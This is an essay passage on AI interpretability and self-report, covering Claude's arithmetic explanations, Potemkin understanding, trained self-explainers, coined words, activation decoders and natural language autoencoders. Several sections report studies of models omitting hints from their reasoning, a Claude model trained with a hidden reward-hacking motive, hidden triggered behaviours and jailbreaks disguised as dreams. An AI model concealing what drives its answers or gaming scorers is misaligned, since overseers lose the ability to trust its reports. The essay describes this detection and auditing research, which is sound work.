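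A behaviour with a trigger is harder for a model to report. The prompt "Do you do anything unusual?" doesn't contain the code word, so the pattern that makes the model switch to French may stay inactive while it answers. The model can produce the words "I answer in French", and nothing suggests that it is hiding the behaviour, but the part that writes the report lacks the information. The add-on helps by supplying the missing activity. Asking is therefore a poor way to find rare failures, because models are least likely to mention behaviours that appear only in unusual cases.

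The constant push also raises a doubt about the successes. A model that has become bolder in general may describe itself as bold simply because it is now more likely to produce bold words, just as a cheerful person answers most questions cheerfully. The report would still be correct, and the fine-tuning would have caused both the behaviour and the description, but the model need not have detected anything about its behaviour. Nor could one expect this effect to produce a correct report of a rule such as "take the second smallest number".

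The cooking model had a name for each ingredient, but the training that taught it the ban also discouraged it from using those names. Engineers can avoid this problem by making the task's outputs different from the words needed to describe it. If the model had chosen ingredients by pressing numbered buttons, a ban on button 4 would not have affected its ability to write "garlic".

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

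The test of faithfulness used so far, whether a model's stated rule predicts its choices, cannot distinguish between procedures that always give the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a case where this test fails when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The model computes the sum along parallel routes. One route estimates the answer at roughly 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and that lead to an answer ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers checked parts of this account with interventions.

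When researchers asked a language model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. This method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately, because predicting text often required it to produce an answer immediately.

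The model's report that it carries would score perfectly on the consistency measure, because carrying gives 95 here and the right answer to every other sum that the model gets right. Even a mistake might not distinguish the two methods. Someone who forgot to carry would get 85, but so would a model whose rough estimate was 88. Only examining the model's internals revealed the difference. This is the clearest case in which a fluent answer would have misled investigators who relied on it alone.

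How much the error matters depends on what the questioner wanted to know. The schoolbook description correctly identifies the function the model computes as addition. But it would mislead someone trying to predict how the model would behave with much longer numbers, because a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine all the digits in between. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and carrying does justify the answer. A person who sees at once that the total is 95 might well give the same explanation to a child.

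Working that a model writes out before it answers can be part of how it reaches the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. Each line the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes "carry the 1" can use those words to produce the next digit.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

Claude added correctly but described its method wrongly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues, examines the opposite problem, in which a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in the missing word of such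 a poem, it picks one that doesn't rhyme, though it recognises this when asked about the result.

They argue that an exam that works for people, like the bar exam, may not work for a model. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, so the exam may not catch its mistakes.

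"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed to recognise examples of it 55 per cent of the time, and the reported failure rate was 40 per cent each for producing and editing examples.

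The simplest of several objections to these results concerns how the error rate for recognising examples was scaled. The researchers set 100 per cent to mean guessing. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so a reported rate of 55 per cent means the models got about 27 or 28 per cent wrong. That is still a lot for models that had just given the right definition, but they answered most questions correctly.

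Another objection is that people can also define concepts they can't apply. Many students can define a sonnet but not write one, and a person can recite the definition of a cognitive bias without spotting it in a friend's story. Hills's account of understanding why already holds that reciting an explanation is not enough. If asking for a definition is a poor test for people too, then the results show that it was the wrong test to use, and comparing models with people would require knowing how often people fail the same tasks.

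A model may also understand a concept but fail to apply it for some other reason. A language model receives text as tokens, not sound, so it can know what a rhyme scheme is and still misjudge whether two words rhyme. The ConceptARC study contains better evidence. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as pictures, its score at the same setting fell from 77.1 to 5.6 per cent. Yet a substantial share of the models' stated rules for these puzzles captured the intended concept, and in those cases the score underestimated what the model had grasped. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Letting o3 run small programs, which it used partly to analyse the pictures, raised its score to 29.2 per cent.

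The models also date from before the middle of 2025, and most of them answered without working through a problem first, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The finding that models contradict themselves holds up despite these objections. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example of a concept, then asked the same model whether it was an example of that concept. The models contradicted themselves to widely varying degrees, which shows that a model did not always use the same rule to produce an example and to judge it.

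A question meant to reveal a model's learned concept has to be about the model's own choices, because a definition of the concept doesn't describe how the model uses it. "The first line rhymes with the third" is a statement about poems, and it can be true whatever the model does when it writes one. Similarly, a medical model asked what pneumonia looks like on a scan would give a good answer from the textbooks in its training data, even if it diagnosed pneumonia by recognising the hospital.

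### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Even a correct statement about the model's own choices may tell an outsider only what they could have worked out without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and other language models a yes-or-no question with a model's answer, and asked them to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. They then repeated the test with the model's explanation of its first answer included. Explanations consistently improved the predictions. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model acting as judge, but only by about 15 for a stronger one, because the stronger judge already predicted fairly well without them. A capable observer could therefore work out much of what the explanations offered without seeing them.

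A model would have privileged access to itself if it could describe itself better than another model could from the same outside evidence. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training several models to explain the same target model. They first used other methods to establish facts about the target, such as what kinds of text activate one of its features. They then fine-tuned each explainer on tens of thousands of these facts and tested it on new ones.

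The first experiment used Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Explainer models received the pattern of one of its features as part of their input and described what activated the feature. An automatic judge scored the descriptions out of 100, giving 76 to a copy of the target and 70 to Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another family. The gap was much larger on complete snapshots of the target's activity, which had not been part of the training. On these, by a different measure, the copy scored 50, Qwen3-8B scored 21, and Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger relative of the target, scored 13. The 70B model's score rose to 34 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activity into the larger model's own format.

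Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, did as well as the target's own copy, and its internal activity has nearly the same format as the target's. The advantage in these numbers therefore seems to come from being able to read that format, which another model can share or partly learn, rather than from privileged access to oneself. The experiment also gave every explainer the target's internal activity, so it did not restrict the others to outside evidence.

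Another of their experiments fits the definition better, because the explainers received only text. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. Models often change their answer to match such a hint. The explainer had to predict whether the target, now Qwen3-8B, would give a different answer without the hint, and if so which one. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a trained Llama 3.1 8B. Without the training, Qwen3-8B got both right 9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer changed in about half.

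This advantage over an outsider is real, but it may have a simple explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint because it tends to arrive at the same answer itself. Likewise, a person asked whether they would have bought a coat without the discount can imagine the full price and see whether they still want it. This kind of self-knowledge is useful, but it doesn't require observing how one makes decisions.

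Fine-tuning a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations may describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers, and looked at the cases where those answers had changed anyway. In these cases, the explanations usually matched the new behaviour, which suggests that the model had not merely memorised what it was taught. The explanations matched it 79 per cent of the time for questions with hints, 82 per cent in a task about whether the model judged a story more kindly when the user told it in the first person, and 63 per cent in a task about whether a user's stated role made the model refuse a request.

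The researchers ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was just easier for any model to predict. They also copied internal activity from one question to another, and found that when this shifted the model's answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a version trained without the penalty, whose explanations matched the original behaviour better than its own. The explanation apparently came to depend on some of the same activity that produced the answer. This is close to meeting the requirement of access, and is stronger evidence than the comparison between different models.

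The effect was still present when 70 per cent of the training explanations were right about the model's current behaviour, but it disappeared when only 60 per cent were. With explanations from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's behaviour only 53 per cent of the time, the trained model still described itself better than it described either original model, though its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. So 70 per cent can't be a general threshold, and an experiment with different training speeds also counted against the simplest explanation of when the effect occurs.

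In the most promising result, the researchers taught the model a new behaviour, answering nonsense questions with fictitious words, but gave it no explanations for those answers. The model still predicted with 90.5 per cent accuracy how its answers would change if the hint were removed. A version that had learned to explain itself but had not learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance.

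However, all these questions name the suspected influence, so like the yes-or-no questions about the coin, they help only someone who already suspects the hint. Training can make such answers quicker and cheaper to get, which matters when there are millions of cases. No one has yet shown that it can make a model report an influence that nobody has asked about. The add-on that Kutsyk and Zieliński built does answer open questions, but it also gives many false reports.

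### Whether better language brings better reports

Reports improved greatly between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at stating what it had learned by fine-tuning. In a later experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey activated the pattern for a concept inside several Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Kutsyk and Zieliński put the success rate at about 20 per cent, with no false alarms when he had changed nothing. Here too, the most capable models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, generally did best, but the order of the others depended on how Anthropic had fine-tuned them as well as on their ability.

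A larger model does not necessarily have access to the right information. Llama 3.1 70B writes better than the 8-billion-weight version, yet it was worse at describing the smaller model's internal activity. In the hint experiment, a few tens of thousands of training examples made far more difference to Qwen3-8B than any plausible gain in fluency could have. The 2026 experiments on training and hidden behaviours mostly used open models with 8 to 14 billion weights, because researchers need to be able to change the models and look inside them. The exact percentages may not apply to the much larger commercial systems of 2026. There is some reason to expect those systems to be better at stating a rule they have deliberately looked for, but much less reason to assume that they notice every influence on their answers.

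False reports are also harder to recognise when a model writes more fluently. GPT-3's failures were easy to spot because the rules it stated did not match what it did. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is clear, correct as arithmetic and what a reader expects, since it resembles the explanations people write. A model trained on millions of good explanations can produce one for almost any answer, whether or not it has access to how it reached that answer.

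False reports from the older of the two add-ons can sound confident. On two of the hidden behaviours it missed, including the switch to French, at least 99 per cent of its replies named some other distinctive behaviour rather than making a bland but harmless remark.

The amount of detail in a model's explanation is also not a reliable sign of its accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

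## Giving a network words for what it has learned

A language model can misreport a concept it has learned because it has no word for the concept, or because the part that writes the report lacks access to the part that does the task. A strawberry classifier can't report what it has learned. Researchers have tried to address these problems by adding words to a model's vocabulary, training translators for its internal activity, and making explanations part of its training. With each method, the main difficulty is checking whether the words accurately describe what the model has learned.

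### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing human words may be the wrong ones for describing what a network has learned. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and nobody has yet identified or named the general idea behind that move. Familiar names can also mislead. OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and his co-authors would rather give it a new label, to remind people that the neuron's concept probably differs from their own.

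One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long phrase can describe what a single word can't. The paper grants that this may be possible, but replies that long descriptions are clumsy and don't combine well, whereas anyone who has the word "house" can form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title, because people can understand a clumsy description. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. The paper replies that a machine that outplays every human probably draws distinctions that humans don't, so the gap may widen. This reply is persuasive for Go but much less so for strawberries.

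Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They added one new token and froze the rest of the model. The token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, started as a copy of the embedding of an existing word with an unrelated meaning. The researchers put the new word into requests of the form "Give me a … answer" and paired these with answers that shared some property, such as being one sentence long. Training then adjusted the new embedding until the word produced answers of that kind. Because nothing else in the model changed, the word could only elicit abilities the model already had.

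The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant, although no training example had defined it. For a word trained on deliberately incorrect answers, Gemma replied that such answers lacked complete, coherent or meaningful content. To check such a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed as they did with the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

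In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word trained on one-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its recipe for tiramisu shrank to little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym, because no English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief".

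They score a word or description by how much of the gap it closes between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

share of gap closed = (x − b) / (t − b),

where b is the ordinary value, t is the value in the training examples and x is the value with the word in the prompt. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65 per cent. Across seven properties, the new words themselves closed 92 per cent of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which a Gemini model compiled from Gemma's replies to twelve questions, closed 83 per cent, and Gemma's most common synonyms closed only 25 per cent.

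Many of the synonyms seem to describe the embedding's starting point rather than what it had learned. Four of the new words started from the embedding of "single". One of these made Gemma overuse the word "like", but Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". None of its synonyms closed more than 2 per cent of the gap in plug-in evaluation, which showed that they were bad descriptions.

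The score is less useful for detecting descriptions that work for the wrong reason. The long description of the wrong-answer word included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters. It closed 127 per cent of the gap, meaning that an automatic judge found the results more incorrect than the training examples. "Talk nonsense" is a different concept from "give a wrong answer", but the score didn't distinguish them because nonsense is also incorrect.

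For most of these words, the researchers chose the concept, and Gemma only had to recognise it in the examples. To learn about a concept a model formed by itself, investigators would have to build the examples from the model's own judgments. Hewitt and colleagues began doing this in their earlier paper, with a word for a model's own notion of a good answer.

### A translator trained by prediction

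An activation decoder reads a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe itself. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the research organisation Transluce to interpret Llama 3.1 8B.

1. Llama reads a text, and the researchers record the activity of one middle layer at each token.
2. An encoder compares this activity with 32,768 patterns, which the researchers call concepts. For each token it keeps the 16 concepts that match most strongly and discards the rest.
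3. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trained weights, receives these concepts together with a question in English.
4. The decoder writes an answer.

The second step is a bottleneck. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit it. The decoder receives the selected concepts but not the full activity, so investigators can trace any answer back to a short list of concepts. A separate automatic system describes each concept in English, based on the texts that activate it most.

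Most of the training needed no labels because the text provided the right answers. The researchers cut web text into stretches of 16 tokens. Llama read two stretches, and the decoder had to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

In one test, the researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. When a prompt disguised a dangerous request as part of a dream, the decoder identified what Llama was about to do in 50 per cent of cases. Every other method they compared, including asking Llama, did so in less than 30 per cent. In another test, they asked Llama for large prime numbers that it couldn't recall, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut".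 When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to say it had used some clever mathematics, while the decoder was much more likely to mention the hint.

The best results on the hints came from a version without the bottleneck, and removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success on one of the jailbreaks. But without the bottleneck, nobody could trace the decoder's answers to a few concepts.

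The result with the primes also has a more mundane explanation. The decoder is a language model, and it received activity from a message that pointed out a shortcut. If it could recover those words, it could infer that Llama would use the shortcut, as any reader of the prompt would. Similarly, a decoder for the pneumonia classifier might detect a metal token in the scan and use its general knowledge of how classifiers go wrong to add that the diagnosis depended on the token. That claim might be true, but the decoder wouldn't have read it from the activity.

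Some of these additions can be checked against the concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too. The evidence is stronger for Llama's frequent claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of these cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent. Earlier researchers had also corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

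### A translator trained by reconstruction

Anthropic trains its decoders by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activity it describes. In the method explained in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a frozen copy of the model reads a text, and the researchers record its activity in one layer at one token as a list of numbers. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives the list and writes a few short paragraphs. A third copy, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the list from the paragraphs alone.

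If h is the original activity, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activity over many texts, then the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training rewards the verbaliser for writing paragraphs that lead to a good reconstruction, while teaching the reconstructor to use them better.

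The untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense, because a language model has never had to read activity from one of its middle layers as if it were a word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

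The score doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which the words meant something else. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the paragraphs, changing their order and translating them into French. The score fell only a little, so most of the information seems to come from the words' ordinary meanings.

The paragraphs still contain many false statements, at a rate that stayed roughly the same throughout training. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Reconstruction does little to prevent such mistakes because the reconstructor is also a language model, and a wrong detail from the right dynasty can still lead it to roughly the right list of numbers. Deleting false claims related to the text worsened the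 reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, so the training rewards some falsehoods. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

The score can also hide omissions. If a detail accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the activity, leaving it out lowers the score by only about 0.01, even if the model's answer depends on that detail.

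The best evidence for the method comes from a case where nobody knew what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where it answered in Russian, the verbaliser's paragraphs mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data.

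Anthropic also tested whether the method could reveal a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model exploited known errors in the systems that score answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with the verbaliser discovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

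The test also shows how a decoder can draw on its own knowledge. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about the scoring errors from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Its paragraphs sometimes named the study, which it may have read from the activity or recalled from its inherited weights. Recall alone can't explain the results, because verbalisers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular quirks but not the scoring errors behind them. Either source would serve an auditor looking for the motive, but someone who wants to know what caused a particular answer needs to know which it was.

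### What a language model can put into words

A good translator can only report what the internal activity lets it put into words. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which investigates how much of a model's internal activity is available for it to talk about. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in its vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. To find these patterns, they calculated how a small change in one layer affects the last layer,

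J = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer),

and averaged over a thousand prompts, so that the result would not depend on one particular context.

The patterns influence the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", the model answered that it had thought of rugby. The model also uses the patterns in reasoning that it doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" appears before it answers. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across a larger set of these two-step questions, replacing the pattern for the unwritten step changed the answer as predicted in 70 per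 cent of cases.

When the researchers recorded how the model represented a concept, the part they could build from a few of these word patterns accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the activity. But swapping that part alone brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest with equal strength.

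Other abilities don't depend on the word patterns. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that when the researchers removed the strongest word patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from passages, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

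Given a text whose lines all break at about the same column, the model continues it with breaks in roughly the right place, so it must be keeping track of the line length. No number words appeared in the researchers' readout while it did this. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty points in the passage, and it correctly answered 46. Changing the patterns for numbers in the forties to the corresponding ones in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model therefore uses a different representation of the length to answer the question than it uses to place the line breaks.

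This resembles a cyclist's ability to balance without being able to state the rule. It also suggests that a shortcut could guide a model's answers without appearing among the words it is ready to produce. The pneumonia classifier's response to a metal token is a plausible candidate, since it was routine and training had rewarded it many times.

The 93 per cent figure is a share of variation, so it doesn't show how much of what a model knows is beyond words. The line lengths weren't beyond words, since they became reportable once someone asked. The technique also finds only patterns that correspond to single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes a phrase to express or has no word at all. Number words in particular may be a poor match for how the model represents small numbers.

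### Names and examples for networks without language

Anthropic's verbaliser and Transluce's decoder both begin as copies of the model they describe. This approach can't work for the strawberry classifier because it has no words, so somebody has to name its features.

Researchers at MIT have developed a way to name what an image classifier has learned. They first separate the classifier's activity into features. A language model that can also process images then generates a name for each feature from the pictures that activate it most. Finally, the researchers train a new classifier that must score each picture for the named concepts and base its decision on those scores. For a picture of a strawberry, the concepts with high scores might be "red", "speckled surface" and "green leaves". The new classifier is somewhat less accurate because it can't use anything in the picture that the names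 leave out.

The explanations therefore describe the new classifier. If a hospital kept using its original network because that network was more accurate, the new classifier's explanations wouldn't show why the original had called a scan pneumonia. The names are also only hypotheses about what each feature responds to. If the language model called a feature "mark in the corner" when the feature responded only to one hospital's metal token, a doctor might not realise that it identified the hospital.

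People can also learn a network's concept without a name for it. Lisa Schut and colleagues showed this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and became far stronger than any human player. Hewitt and colleagues describe how Schut's group searched AlphaZero for concepts beyond human chess knowledge, then taught them to four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title in some form of the game. The grandmasters studied chess positions and the moves AlphaZero chose in them. They then tried new positions that called for the same concept, and chose AlphaZero's moves more often than they had before the lessons.

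This is a direct check, because someone who has grasped the concept should be able to predict the network's move in a new position. But with only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The players might also have learned a concept without being able to put it into words, which the network can't do either. Finally, the method needs learners who are nearly able to grasp the concept already. Chess has grandmasters, but there may be nobody comparable for a network that detects patterns in tumour tissue.

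### Explanations as part of training

All these methods add words after a network has learned its task. *Tell Me Why!*, a 2022 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind, instead used language during training. The researchers trained agents in a simulated environment to pick the odd one out among several objects. In one experiment, the odd object differed in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three was enough to find it. The agents also had to produce explanations, and for each agent these always named the same property. Later the researchers separated the properties, so that one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture. The agents tended to choose by the property their explanations had named.

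The words changed which concept the agents learned. An agent that has to say "colour" must represent colour somewhere, and the part that chooses an object can then use that representation too. The network that sorted stars and moons might have learned to use shape if its training had also required it to say whether each picture had points.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a large language model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the word patterns the training had introduced undid most of the improvement.

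Training a network on explanations can therefore influence what it learns, but it makes the explanations less useful as evidence. An agent learns to say "colour" because its teachers reward it for doing so. If it had found the right object by its shape while saying "colour", training would not have penalised the mismatch, because both outputs would have been correct. Only the later test, which separated the properties, showed which property the agent used.

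A translator for a frozen network can't change what the network has learned, so it describes the network that people will use, including any shortcut, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. Engineers could retrain the pneumonia classifier until a translator stopped mentioning metal tokens. The classifier might then have stopped using the tokens, or it might still be using them but representing them in a way the translator couldn't read. To find out which, the engineers would need a check that wasn't used in the retraining.

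### Checking the translator

The main objection to translators is that they are also networks that nobody fully understands. If a decoder indicates that the pneumonia classifier looks for metal tokens, investigators have to ask what the decoder has learned, and using a second decoder to check the first would raise the same question.

Researchers can compare a translator's words with the network's behaviour and internal activity without understanding how the translator works. People use a thermometer in the same way, without knowing how it was made, once it has given the right readings in ice and boiling water. The objection would be decisive if the words could be compared only with other words, but its strength instead depends on how much the available comparisons can rule out.

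Testing descriptions by prediction rules out those that don't help anyone foresee what the network will do, but it can't separate "looks for metal tokens" from "recognises the hospital" as long as the two occur together in the scans. Reconstruction doesn't require anyone to know the right description in advance, so researchers can apply it to any activity they record. But a description can pass this test despite related falsehoods or small omissions, and the findings about word patterns suggest that small parts of the activity can matter a lot.

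Interventions come closest to testing the causal claims in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, which the model normally completed with "rabbit". The verbaliser's paragraphs mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout these paragraphs, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activity. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's own activity. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". However, the change may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had been planning.

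Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked the model for an odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's paragraphs. Adding the resulting difference to the model's activity made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't introduce any number for the model to repeat. This is good evidence that the paragraphs captured something that influenced the choice, but it is limited because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own models.

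An unreliable translator can still be useful for finding shortcuts. If it suggests that the pneumonia classifier depends on a metal token, engineers can cover the token in a few hundred scans and see whether the diagnoses change. The test result would then be the evidence, and if the suggestion was wrong, the engineers would have lost an afternoon.

If a translator doesn't mention a shortcut, engineers can conclude much less. The line lengths guided the model's output but did not appear in the readout, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Examining every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because their verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each one it examines. Auditors of longer transcripts have to choose which parts to examine,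 and may miss a rare shortcut that the model uses only in the other parts.
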